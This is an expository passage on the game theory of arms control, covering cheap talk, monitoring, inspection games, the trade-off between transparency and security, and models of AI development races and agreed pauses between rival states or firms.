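In the example, the dividing lines fall at costs of 0.125 and 0.375. An aggressive government says "dove" because this gives it a 62.5 per cent chance of facing an unarmed rival, compared with 25 per cent if it says "hawk". A government in the middle group cares most about matching its rival, and saying "hawk" guarantees a match. A high-cost government avoids saying "hawk" because this would draw it into a race three times out of four.

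The exchange stops the spread because it removes the middle group from among the doves. A government that hears "dove" knows that its rival is either peaceful or very aggressive, and it can afford to trust the rival if the very aggressive kind is rare. How rare it must be is easy to underestimate. Solving the model's equations for evenly distributed costs and d = 1.5 gives these chances:

| Governments that always build | Both hold back | One builds alone | Both build |
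|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 45.3% | 15.6% | 39.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 87.7% | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% |

Without talk, both governments build every time in all three rows. Baliga and Sjöström proved that talk can bring the probability of a race close to zero, but in this example that requires a rival population with almost no committed aggressors. Talk also creates a new danger, because a peaceful government may trust an aggressive one and end up unarmed. Cheap talk cannot remove this danger without making a race certain again, because an aggressive government will not identify itself. Even when aggressors are very rare, talk may not prevent a race. In another equilibrium with the same messages, both sides hold back only about half the time, and both can always ignore what they hear.

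Baliga and Sjöström see these types in British and German naval diplomacy. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, proposed a pause in battleship building that Britain apparently meant to honour, and Germany refused. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of the British fleet, without intending to respect the limit. The cases illustrate how hard it is to tell sincere doves from insincere ones, but they are less useful as a test of the model, in which two hawkish announcements have to reassure both sides.

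The model applies only when each side probably prefers mutual restraint. If both governments know that they are in a prisoner's dilemma that will be played only once, talk is useless. Talk also cannot fix a faulty warning system, because a government's honest account of its intentions does not stop its rival's radar from raising a false alarm.

Outside the model, a statement can have consequences for the speaker because of how the listener reacts. A government that feels threatened may arm, seek allies or strike first. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) shows that when a government has such options, an adversary's statements can change its view of that adversary's intentions, even if they carry no direct penalty. Friendly statements can also put the speaker at a disadvantage. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) points out that a government that seems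 eager for arms control invites demands for concessions in other disputes, and that refusing to answer a hotline can serve as a show of resolve.

### Comparing evidence

Under private monitoring, two honest rivals face a problem that more accurate sensors do not solve. A ignores its own alarm because it believes B has shown restraint. If the two sides reported their alarms to each other, both would know when to respond. But a report that starts a race also hurts the state that makes it, so A would rather keep quiet. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, identifies this as a general difficulty with sanctions that penalise the accuser. Rewarding the accuser does not solve it, because A would then invent alarms.

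A suitable penalty can remove both temptations. Suppose that after A reports an alarm, a public coin toss decides whether the next period brings a race or a period in which B holds back while A advances. A gets either 1 or 5, an average of 3, which is what it would have received by staying silent (leaving aside the effect of later alarms). B gets 1 or 0, an average of 0.5. A therefore has no reason to lie, but it has no reason to tell the truth either, a weakness this scheme shares with belief-free equilibria.

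Cheating is easier to expose when there are more participants, because the others may not need every player's report. Compte proves a folk theorem for three or more players and shows that two players can almost always come close to an efficient outcome. He also finds that players can lose less to deterrence by saving up their observations and revealing them later. In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, Matsushima and Kandori (1998) construct equilibria in which players volunteer what they have seen. Their motivating case is a firm with low sales that suspects secret price cutting while its competitors suspect nothing.

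These results show that messages can help patient players, but not that they are necessary. Sugaya's folk theorem for two players doesn't require messages, and Sugaya (2011) proved the same for any number of players. *On Communication and Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2016) instead holds the discount factor fixed. It studies firms that can't see their competitors' prices or sales, and identifies conditions under which unverifiable messages allow almost perfect collusion. Without messages, every equilibrium falls short of that by a definite margin.

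A message that nobody can check can still expose a cheat. Awaya and Krishna (2019) give a simple example in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, shown here with the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9. In each period, each state sees a red or blue signal. Each colour appears half the time whatever anyone does, so a state learns nothing about its rival from its own signal. But the two states' signals match 98 per cent of the time if both hold back, and only half the time if either advances.

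Without messages, the states race for ever and get 1 each, because nothing a state does changes what its rival is likely to see or do later. Suppose instead that, at the end of each period, each state announces the colour it saw, and both race for ever after the first mismatch. A state that cheats cannot tell which colour its rival saw, so any announcement it makes has a 50 per cent chance of causing a mismatch. A state that has held back has no reason to lie, since a false report would almost certainly cause one. Honest states then average 2.69, allowing for accidental mismatches.

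Awaya and Krishna also prove a general limit on average payoffs when players cannot exchange messages. Let η be the most that one player can change the probabilities of what the others see, M the largest payoff, and δ the discount factor. Average payoffs cannot exceed those of a one-shot arrangement in which no player could gain more than 2ηMδ²/(1 − δ) by committing to a single action instead of following the arrangement. With M = 5, δ = 0.9 and η = 0.001, the maximum gain is 0.081, and the two states can average at most about 1.24 each.

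Messages would be useless if the signals matched more closely when both states advanced, because a cheating state could then announce a colour at random and produce exactly the pattern expected from honest states.

The result therefore carries over from firms to governments only if cheating makes a state's own information a worse guide to what the other side sees. Two firms that charge similar prices see their sales rise and fall together, and a secret price cut weakens that link. A state with a hidden weapons laboratory still receives the same satellite images and seismic readings as before, so it can report them all truthfully without raising suspicion. The method suits tasks that a state can complete only if it doesn't cheat, such as a joint research project that needs the same scientists and machines as a secret programme would.

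Deterrence also depends on how many exchanges fit within the response window. A 50 per cent chance of exposure in each exchange is a strong deterrent if there is time for many, but a weak one if there is time for only one. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends the folk theorem to evidence that arrives late by having players wait before they respond, but the result holds only for patient players. Governments must also be able to report safely. Coe and Vaynman warn that voluntary reports can let a rival infer military secrets that a state never meant to disclose, which is a smaller worry for a firm sharing its sales figures.

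### Rules that both sides can recognise

Rivals cannot discuss every incident before responding to it. A norm can help by giving them a shared rule about what counts as a violation and what response to expect. Suppose A answers an alarm with the four-period race described earlier. If B knows the rule, it will expect A to stop after four periods. Otherwise, it may mistake the punishment for a new defection and respond with a longer race of its own. Hotlines and rules for encounters between warships can prevent similar misunderstandings.

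Norms can arise without negotiation. Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had forgotten to agree on a place, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station. He called such solutions focal points because people choose them expecting others to do the same. Farrell and Rabin think economists have overemphasized focal points, since most people can talk and usually find a better meeting place that way. They concede that a rigid convention may do better when the parties have conflicting preferences and neither is in charge, which is usually the case in arms control.

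Zero is an obvious focal point. Schelling's example was poison gas in the Second World War. The armies could converge on using none without discussion, whereas "some" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. A ban also makes evidence easier to interpret. Suppose monitoring has a 10 per cent chance of spotting any given weapon in each period. Under a ban, a state that hides ten weapons has a 65 per cent chance of being caught with at least one in a given period, and a single sighting proves the violation. Under a limit of 100, a state with 110 weapons would produce 11 sightings on average instead of 10, and the count commonly varies by three in either direction by chance.

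Coe and Vaynman reach the opposite conclusion about nuclear weapons. They argue that, for a state with advanced nuclear technology, a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a ban, because a small breach of a ban changes the balance of power much more. The earlier formula for the required detection probability, q, shows how both arguments can be right. If cheating on a ban raises T to 9, q must be at least 0.33. A state that needs ten hidden weapons to gain this advantage has a 65 per cent chance of being caught, so the ban holds. If one weapon is enough, the chance is only 10 per cent and the ban fails. Under a limit of 100 warheads, ten extra might raise T only to 3.1, and a q of about 0.006 would be enough if there were no false alarms.

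A ban is easier to police when the weapon matters only in large quantities, as poison gas usually does on a battlefield. When the first few weapons are decisive, the clarity of a ban may not make up for the greater temptation to cheat. Negotiators can also choose which activity to ban. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, is easier to monitor than a ban on turning it into weapons, because the production plants are large and few.

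Rivals may be able to agree only on norms of behaviour for new weapons that are hard to count. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues that such norms could foster stability, though less concretely than verifiable limits on types and numbers. Norms still require political will, which the report finds lacking among all the relevant competitors.

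### Can norms change what states want?

A rule that only coordinates expectations leaves the temptation payoff T at 5, so a government that is sure nobody will notice a violation still has an incentive to commit one. Constructivist scholars of international relations, including Nina Tannenwald on nuclear weapons and Richard Price on chemical weapons, argue that norms can also change a state's interests and how it sees itself, so that its leaders come to see a weapon as something a civilised country does not use.

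Suppose a government feels a loss of 3 when it betrays a rival that is holding back, whether or not anyone finds out. In the payoff table, T then falls from 5 to 2, below C, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Restraint can now survive without monitoring if each side is confident that the other feels the same way. Farrell and Rabin note that people who play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if it were a stag hunt. That makes the constructivist claim more plausible, but the evidence may not apply to governments, which decide through ministries and committees and have far more at stake.

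The two views make clearly different predictions only where a violation would go undetected. The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 fits both, because any attack would be obvious and might bring retaliation. A government that passed up a safe opportunity to cheat would be better evidence that norms change what states want, but such decisions leave few traces. A government may also hold back because the weapon is expensive or of little use.

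A norm may matter even if only some of a government's employees accept it. A scientist who finds a weapon abhorrent may refuse to work on it or tell outsiders about it, which raises q even if the leadership feels no guilt. Insiders can reveal what foreign intelligence has missed. Coe and Vaynman recount that most of Iraq's biological weapons programme stayed hidden for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, though he left because of a family dispute.

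## Inspection games and the security cost of being inspected

The detection probability q has so far been fixed. In practice, it depends on how often an inspector chooses to look and how much the inspected state chooses to let her see.

### How often to inspect

Inspection games grew out of arms control in the early 1960s. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. He treated the contest as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain was the other's loss. Michael Maschler dropped that assumption in 1966 because a detected violation is bad for both sides. The violator faces punishment, and the inspector has failed to prevent the violation. Rudolf Avenhaus, Morton Canty and others later adapted the theory to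 nuclear safeguards, where inspections can miss violations, raise false alarms or come too late.

Suppose a state gains 2 from an undetected violation and loses 8 from a detected one. The inspector loses 1 whenever she inspects and 20 whenever she misses a violation. An inspection always detects a violation if there is one. The inspector's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | State complies | State violates |
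|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | −1, 0 | −1, −8 |
| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | −20, 2 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the state complies and she wastes her money. If she stops, the state violates. In equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. If she inspects with probability x, the state's expected gain from a violation is 2(1 − x) − 8x, which is zero when x is 20 per cent. If the state violates with probability y, she loses 20y on average by staying away and 1 by inspecting, and these are equal when y is 5 per cent.

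If inspections find only half of all violations, the inspector must inspect 40 per cent of the time to keep q, the chance of catching a violation, at 0.2. Each inspection is also worth less to her, so the state can violate 10 per cent of the time before she prefers to inspect constantly. If inspections find fewer than 20 per cent of violations, no inspection schedule deters the state, because even constant inspection leaves q under 0.2. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) gives the general condition that q must exceed the violator's gain divided by the sum of its gain and its loss, which here is 2/(2 + 8).

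Avenhaus also compares the theory with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. The share of passengers checked was roughly what the model predicts from the fare and the fine. The model also predicts that fines will just cover the cost of the checks, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suspects that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors. The equilibrium depends on surprise, which may be hard to achieve when foreign inspectors need visas, because their applications alert the host state.

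### Heavier penalties and announced schedules

Suppose the penalty for a violation rises from 8 to 18. The inspector now needs to inspect only 10 per cent of the time, but the state still violates 5 per cent of the time. The violation rate is the one that makes the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so it depends on her costs, 1 and 20. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the violation rate. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, drew the same conclusion about criminals and the police.

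The result is fragile. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx 2002) recounts an objection by the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen that it fails if offenders can choose how serious an offence to commit, or if the police can announce a policy and stick to it. Franckx finds that small changes in penalties do not affect the pattern of offending, but large ones can. The same is true in the inspection example. If inspections find only 15 per cent of violations, a state that faces a penalty of 8 always violates. Raising the penalty to 18 lowers the required q to 0.1, which the inspector can achieve, and the violation rate falls to a third.

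Announcing the inspection schedule has a larger effect. Suppose inspections are perfect and the inspector commits to inspecting 21 per cent of the time. The state gets 0 from complying and −0.1 on average from violating, so it complies. The inspector's average loss falls from 1 to 0.21. Maschler noticed this possibility, which theorists call inspector leadership. When the inspector can commit in this way, heavier penalties would let her announce fewer inspections without causing any violations.

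The inspector has to keep inspecting a state that she expects to comply, which is difficult because she could save money by staying at home. A treaty could commit her to inspecting by fixing the inspection rate and using a public random draw to decide when she visits.

A fixed number of visits works less well. Suppose there are three suspicious tremors, the inspector can inspect only one, and the state sees whether she has used her inspection. The state's payoffs are unchanged. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) generalises Dresher's solution, and under its formula she inspects the first tremor with probability one seventh, the second with probability one seventh and the last with probability five sevenths. She saves the inspection because it deters only while she still has it. Even if she announces these probabilities, the state complies until she has used her inspection and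 then violates. The state therefore violates in two cases out of seven. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty might instead specify an overall inspection frequency. Under such a rule, the inspector would never visibly run out of inspections.

False alarms slightly raise the lowest useful find rate, because a state that complies still risks being accused. If an inspection falsely accuses an honest state 5 per cent of the time, and a false accusation lowers that state's payoff by 4, the lowest useful rate rises from 20 to 22 per cent. Announcement still works when false alarms are possible. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends it to inspections that take place over time.

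Timing also matters if a violator's gain grows until it is caught. Suppose an inspection at the end of each year always finds a violation, and a violating state gains steadily until it is caught. With no other inspection, the penalty must be at least a full year's gain to deter a violation. One perfect extra inspection at mid-year halves the required penalty, because no violation can run for more than six months. If the extra inspection finds only half of violations, Avenhaus's equations imply that it should come after four months and that the penalty must be at least eight months' gain. These calculations help inspectors act within the response window, if the state lets them in.

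### Choosing to be open or closed

Coe and Vaynman make that choice part of their model. State A monitors and state B may arm. They bargain over disputed issues worth 1 per period in total, so the whole dispute is worth 1/(1 − δ). In each period A either ends the game with a costly action, which may be war, sanctions or its own arms build-up, or offers B a division of the issues. B then decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it can secretly invest in a weapon.

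If B's investment succeeds, everyone learns of the new weapon at once, since B wants to use it as leverage. If it fails, B can try again, and a public signal at the start of the next period reveals the failed attempt with probability q, which rises with openness. The signal never gives a false alarm.

Openness also affects how a conflict would go. Inspectors may learn where to aim missiles or find that the inspected state's army is weaker than it looks. Coe and Vaynman therefore assume that openness never helps B in a conflict and never hurts A.

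Without a deal, B stays closed and arms whenever it has the chance. It stays closed because A would exploit what it learned. Coe and Vaynman stress that B is not trying to conceal its arming, which A fully expects. A may respond by attacking or building up its own forces, or it may tolerate B's arming if those responses would leave it worse off.

A deal can save both sides these costs. B agrees not to arm, and A offers it a better share of the disputed issues. If A catches B cheating, they go back to behaving as they would without a deal. A deal in which B stays closed is possible if and only if

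δ[λ + q(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλ(W − Y) − k.

The symbols, some of them changed here to avoid clashes with earlier ones, have these meanings:

- k is the cost to B of investing for one period, and λ is the chance that the investment succeeds.
- q is the detection probability while B is closed.
- W is B's expected payoff once it has the weapon.
- X and Y are what A and B can expect if the deal collapses before B has the weapon.
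- G is the gain from having a deal, 1/(1 − δ) − X − Y.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to invest. With probability λ, B gets the weapon next period and receives W instead of Y, and it pays k whether or not it succeeds. The left-hand side is what B risks by investing. A can offer B at most G on top of Y, since a more generous offer would leave A better off without a deal. B loses this reward if the investment succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if the investment fails and A detects it. These events have a combined probability of λ + q(1 − λ).

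Let δ = 0.9, so the dispute is worth 10. A conflict with B closed gives A 5 and B 4, and destroys the remaining 1. If B has the weapon, it can expect 8. Investing costs 0.36 and succeeds one time in five. A prefers conflict to letting B arm, so G = 1. B's temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 − 0.36, or 0.36. The amount at risk, 0.18 + 0.72q, must at least equal this temptation, so q must be at least 0.25. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

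### Too much openness

Suppose A's satellites and spies achieve a q of only 0.1. B could open itself to inspectors, but the deal must then meet two conditions. The first is the inequality above, with q, X and Y at their values when B is open. The second is

Z + λW + (1 − λ)Y − k/δ ≤ 1/(1 − δ),

where Y is still B's payoff when closed and Z is what A could get from a conflict while B is open. The other terms on the left are what B could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming. If the two sides' alternatives add up to more than the whole dispute is worth, no division can satisfy both. This is the security requirement. In the example Z can be at most 5.6, so inspections may improve A's prospects in a conflict by no more than 0.6.

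Whether B can meet both requirements depends on how much A learns from the inspections. Suppose each ten-percentage-point increase in q also shifts a fixed amount of the conflict payoff from B to A.

| Shift from B to A per ten points of q | Lowest q that deters B | Highest q that keeps A to the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 30% |

Only one level of openness is acceptable at a shift of 0.2, and none is acceptable at larger shifts. The lowest q rises because A can demand more as its position improves, which leaves less to reward B with.

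How steep the trade-off is depends on what else inspectors might see. Coe and Vaynman compare a state where civilian firms own the relevant sites and a free press already reports on the armed forces with one where the army runs the sites and the government hides its weaknesses. Inspections are far more dangerous for the more secretive state. A third party could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether B was complying, but B would have to trust that A had not recruited any of the third party's inspectors.

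In the basic model, only one state can arm. A deal is harder to reach when both can, because the same gain G has to reward both. If A faced the same temptation of 0.36 as B and G were still 1, a closed deal would require each to detect the other with a probability of 75 per cent instead of 25. In the version where both can arm, Coe and Vaynman find that a severe trade-off on either side is enough to rule out a deal.

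### Can hidden cheating alone prevent agreement?

This model is the basis for Coe and Vaynman's claim that secret cheating only partly explains why arms control is rare. If B wants a deal, it can let inspectors in until A is satisfied. If the inspectors learn nothing else of military use, the inspections do not harm B's security, and a deal is always possible in the model. On this view, secrecy persists because A cannot promise to ignore what it learns. Coe and Vaynman add that the result holds however tempting the weapon is and however slowly A can respond. With perfect monitoring, A sees B's arming as soon as it starts, so the deal gives B no extra head start.

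That argument holds only if B is unlikely to finish the weapon before A receives its next signal. Coe and Vaynman assume short periods, which makes λ small. If λ is 0.5 in the example, B's temptation is 1.44, but B risks losing only 0.9 even under perfect monitoring. If B can complete the weapon between signals, hidden cheating is enough to prevent a deal.

They also assume that there are no false alarms, remarking that a modest number would make deals harder without changing the results qualitatively. That may understate the problem. If openness carries no security cost and any alarm, true or false, leads to a conflict, a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent per period raises the lowest q that deters B from 25 to 54 per cent. When the false-alarm probability is above about 13 per cent, no deal is possible even if A detects every attempt to cheat, because an honest state expects to lose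 its reward too soon.

Openness can also help here, since an accused state can invite the inspectors back to settle the matter. A return visit can show whether a building contains missiles, but the purpose of a dual-use laboratory may stay unclear even after one. Openness therefore seems most likely to help with weapons that an inspector can recognise on sight.

Their other simplification, that monitoring costs nothing, matters less. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a high enough cost could rule out a deal but expect this to be rare, because inspectors are cheap compared with armies. In the example, a deal saves the two sides 0.1 per period. If monitoring cost half of that, q would have to be 75 per cent, and if it cost more than 60 per cent, no q would be high enough. Few past inspection regimes are likely to have come close to that, though monitoring a technology spread over thousands of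 civilian sites might.

### Preferring to be a mystery

A state may also refuse inspectors because they would find nothing. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may or may not have weapons of mass destruction and a big power considering an attack. By refusing inspections, the small power keeps the big power unsure whether it has these weapons.

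Suppose, as a simplified example, that an attack is worth 3 to the big power if the small one is unarmed and −6 if it is armed. The big power attacks only if it thinks the chance of weapons is below one third. If it puts that chance at 40 per cent for states that refuse inspections, an unarmed state is safe as long as it refuses them. Letting inspectors in would show that it is unarmed and invite an attack.

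Ambiguity thus substitutes for weapons, and Baliga and Sjöström find that it reduces the small power's incentive to acquire them. Banning ambiguity could therefore encourage proliferation. But an unarmed state's bluff works only if some of the states that refuse inspections are armed, and they note that it does not always prevent an attack. The big power may also make a serious mistake because it lacks information.

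Talk can help avoid such mistakes. In the model, when the big power most needs to know the truth, it can send a tough message that leads to inspections. Such messages always raise the risk that the small power will arm. Without that added risk, the big power would always send them, and the small power could not tell from them how much the big power needed the inspections.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, by contrast, B is hiding its other military secrets, and A learns of any completed weapon at once. Inspectors who could report only "weapon" or "no weapon" would satisfy a state that was protecting its other secrets, but not one that was bluffing, because a bluffing state does not want its rival to learn that it has no weapon. Iraq before 2003 is the usual example of such a bluff, with Iran as the intended audience, but Coe and Vaynman cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence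 for this motive and ample evidence against it.

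## Models of races in which one hidden advance can decide the outcome

In Coe and Vaynman's model, hidden cheating alone can rule out a deal only if a state can finish its weapon before its rival receives the next signal. This may be normal for some technologies. A state that wins outright, or gains an irreversible lead, has much less to fear from a later race.

The trigger strategy shows how much the threat weakens. Suppose a secret advance has a probability s of succeeding before the rival can respond. If it succeeds, the state receives T = 5 in every later period. If it fails, both sides race and the state receives R = 1. Restraint holds if

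C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[sT + (1 − s)R].

With C = 3 and δ = 0.9, s can be at most 0.44. Even as δ approaches 1, s cannot exceed (C − R)/(T − R), which is 0.5. Greater patience, which normally makes restraint easier, soon stops helping here because a patient state cares more about both a lasting punishment and a lasting victory.

### Why a promise cannot survive a large shift in power

A state that expects to fall permanently behind may attack before that happens. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why its rival may be unable to prevent the attack by offering concessions.

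Suppose two states divide benefits worth 10 per period, or 100 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. State A could secure 60 by fighting now, but only 30 by fighting after State B has a new weapon. B can offer A all 10 of this period's benefits and promise a generous share later, but once it has the weapon, it has no reason to leave A with more than 30, which is worth 27 today. A can therefore count on at most 37 from peace, so it fights, even if the war destroys some of the benefits. If the weapon reduced what A could secure by fighting later only to 56, A could count on 60.4 from peace and would accept it. The shift therefore has to be large and fast to cause a war.

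Powell finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over territory that affects future bargaining power. In the pre-emptive case, according to Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), a state must either strike first or let its opponent gain the advantage of doing so.

Secrecy matters because a state that sees a weapons programme early enough may be able to stop it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes an argument for this by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014). New weapons take years to build, so a stronger state that can see all of a rival's investment can attack before the weapons are ready. This prospect deters the rival from investing, and the shift in power never happens. On this view, preventive war requires some concealment.

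The argument depends on a preventive attack being feasible and worth the consequences. A government that sees a nuclear-armed rival building a dangerous technology may still not dare to bomb the laboratories. In that case, even perfect monitoring would not prevent the shift.

### Stopping a race that may end in disaster

The decisive event may also be an accident that ruins both sides. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this possibility with two competing firms, and suggest that the model may also apply to states such as the United States and China.

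Each firm advances its technology at a constant speed until it chooses to stop, after which it cannot restart. Its profit grows at a rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. This profit function is the easiest to work with. While either firm is advancing, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at a hazard rate λ. Once both have stopped, this risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

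If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by the time λ reaches α. A firm that stops then knows that its rival will see this and will no longer gain enough from advancing alone to justify the risk. The firms would jointly prefer to stop earlier, when λ reaches α − β, because their profits grow only at that rate when both advance. With α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and a hazard that starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, they would jointly choose to stop after 0.6 periods but actually stop after 2.3.

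If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, a firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. Monitoring here detects restraint, whereas in the earlier models it detected cheating. A firm that stops first falls behind and remains exposed to disaster until its rival learns that it has stopped.

To isolate the effect of the delay, Fudenberg and Koh hold λ constant at a level above α, so that both firms would gain by stopping together immediately. Racing for ever is nevertheless an equilibrium if the average delay exceeds

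(λ − α + β)/(rα),

where r is the discount rate. With λ = 1, r = 0.1 and the same α and β as before, the limit is 15 periods. That is surprisingly long, since a race in this example ends in disaster after one period on average. At the limit, the rival has only about a 6 per cent chance of hearing the news in time. Stopping is still as good as racing, because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as a race.

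With a shorter delay, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, but each would prefer the other to stop first. This can lead to a brief standoff, which is shorter when news arrives faster because the firms gain less by holding out. With a longer delay, the firms might still stop together, but the model does not guarantee it.

### When faster detection makes stopping harder

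Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm doubt whether its rival is rational. An irrational firm never stops. If the average delay is two periods, the numbers above divide trust into three zones:

- If a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below 8.7 per cent, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- Between 8.7 and 17.4 per cent, rational firms may stop immediately or race for ever. Both are equilibria.
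- Above 17.4 per cent, a race between rational firms is no longer certain in any equilibrium. At 30 per cent, for example, the chance that two rational firms both race for ever is at most 24 per cent.

These thresholds are so low only because the race is so deadly, with a hazard of 1. If the hazard were 0.6, every equilibrium would be a race to disaster whenever the chance that the rival is rational was below about 38 per cent.

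As detection gets faster, outcomes can get worse before they get better. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. The table shows a firm's expected payoff from four plans, as a multiple of its current profit. In the first two plans, a rational rival stops on an agreed date. In the third, a rational rival races until it learns that the firm has stopped. In the last, both firms race for ever.

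| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Race until news arrives, then stop | Stop first | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 periods | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 period | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| A quarter of a period | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a delay of three periods, keeping to the agreed date is slightly better than waiting for proof, so an agreement to stop can hold. With a delay of one period, a firm loses so little by waiting that waiting is the better plan. Each firm therefore waits for the other, and since stopping first is still worse than racing, neither ever stops. With a delay of a quarter of a period, an agreed date still fails, but stopping first is no longer worse than racing, so one firm can stop and the other can follow. Even so, the model shows only that the chance of two rational firms racing for ever is at most about 56 per cent.

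This result assumes that stopping is permanent. If a firm could start again, it could respond to a broken agreement by resuming the race, so it would lose less by stopping on the agreed date. Fudenberg and Koh note that threats to resume could support earlier stopping but also prolong a race.

### Pacing, racing and hidden progress

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below one. There is a risk only while at least one firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, so a pause does not end the risk until safety catches up. Racing means advancing at full speed, and pacing means staying exactly level with safety.

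In the simplest version, the hazard λ is the same at every point above the safety level. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so both prefer pacing if λ is at least that high. If one firm slows down while its rival races, its profit growth falls by more, (1 − g)α, because it gains nothing from a slower rival. Racing is the best reply to racing as long as λ is no higher than that amount. When λ is between the two values, there is one equilibrium in which both firms pace and another in which both race. If α is 0.2 a year, β is 0.1 and g is 0.5, this range runs from 5 to 10 per cent a year.

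So far each firm has seen the other's progress immediately. In practice, a laboratory may work on a system for months before releasing it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees only what a firm has deployed, and only deployed systems create profits and risk. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. If both race from then on, the rival never catches up.

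Their Proposition 4 distinguishes three cases, shown here for a constant hazard. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing fails at any lag, because each firm would rather race even if its rival responded immediately. If λ is between that cutoff and (1 − g)α, pacing can last only if the lag L is no longer than a maximum, L*. If λ is at or above (1 − g)α, pacing can last at any lag, because each firm would pace whatever it saw its rival do.

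To find L*, compare pacing with cheating, again as multiples of current profit. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Cheating is worth

B(L) = 1/a − e^(−aL)[1/a − 1/(a + β(1 − g))],

where a = r − α + βg + λ. L* is the lag at which the two are equal. If r is 0.12 and λ is 0.06, pacing is worth 14.3. Cheating is worth 12.5 if the rival responds immediately and more with every year of secrecy, and it reaches 14.3 after about three years.

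| Annual hazard above the safety level | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 5.5% | 1.5 years |
| 6% | 3.0 years |
| 8% | 11.2 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

The longest lag at which pacing is possible is very sensitive to the hazard, which governments can only guess at. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes pacing possible but cannot guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the firms could shorten the lag by reporting progress before release.

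Here, too, they model profit-maximising firms but think the results might apply to competition between the United States and China. A firm that falls behind in this model earns less but can always keep racing, whereas a state with a large enough military lead might be able to disarm its rival or coerce it into giving up. This difference could matter a great deal, because the rival could then no longer punish anyone.

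### An agreement with a clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) models states directly and assumes that the response window shrinks. In the model, a leader and a follower agree to pause the development of advanced AI for 36 months. The follower is six months behind. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, but it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. If the leader stood still, the follower would need 12 months to catch up.

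During the pause neither side's AI improves, so the visible gap stays the same. But both sides keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more computing power and closes the gap faster. It takes 12 months to catch up if it starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later, and 5.7 months if it starts two years later.

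Gan treats being overtaken as losing the strategic position. The leader's response window is therefore the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme. If the leader discovers the breakout within this window, it can restart its programme and start an open race.

The payoffs combine the value of surviving (1), the value of strategic control (4, shared equally if both race), the costs of developing (0.8) or pausing (0.2), and the chance of catastrophe. That chance is 10 per cent if neither side advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do:

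- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

The threat to restart is credible because R is higher than S. Since this game has no discounting, a state does not gain from a breakout if its chance of success is at most (C − R)/(T − R). The same limit applied to very patient states in the trigger strategy. With these payoffs it is 1.5/2.2, or 68 per cent.

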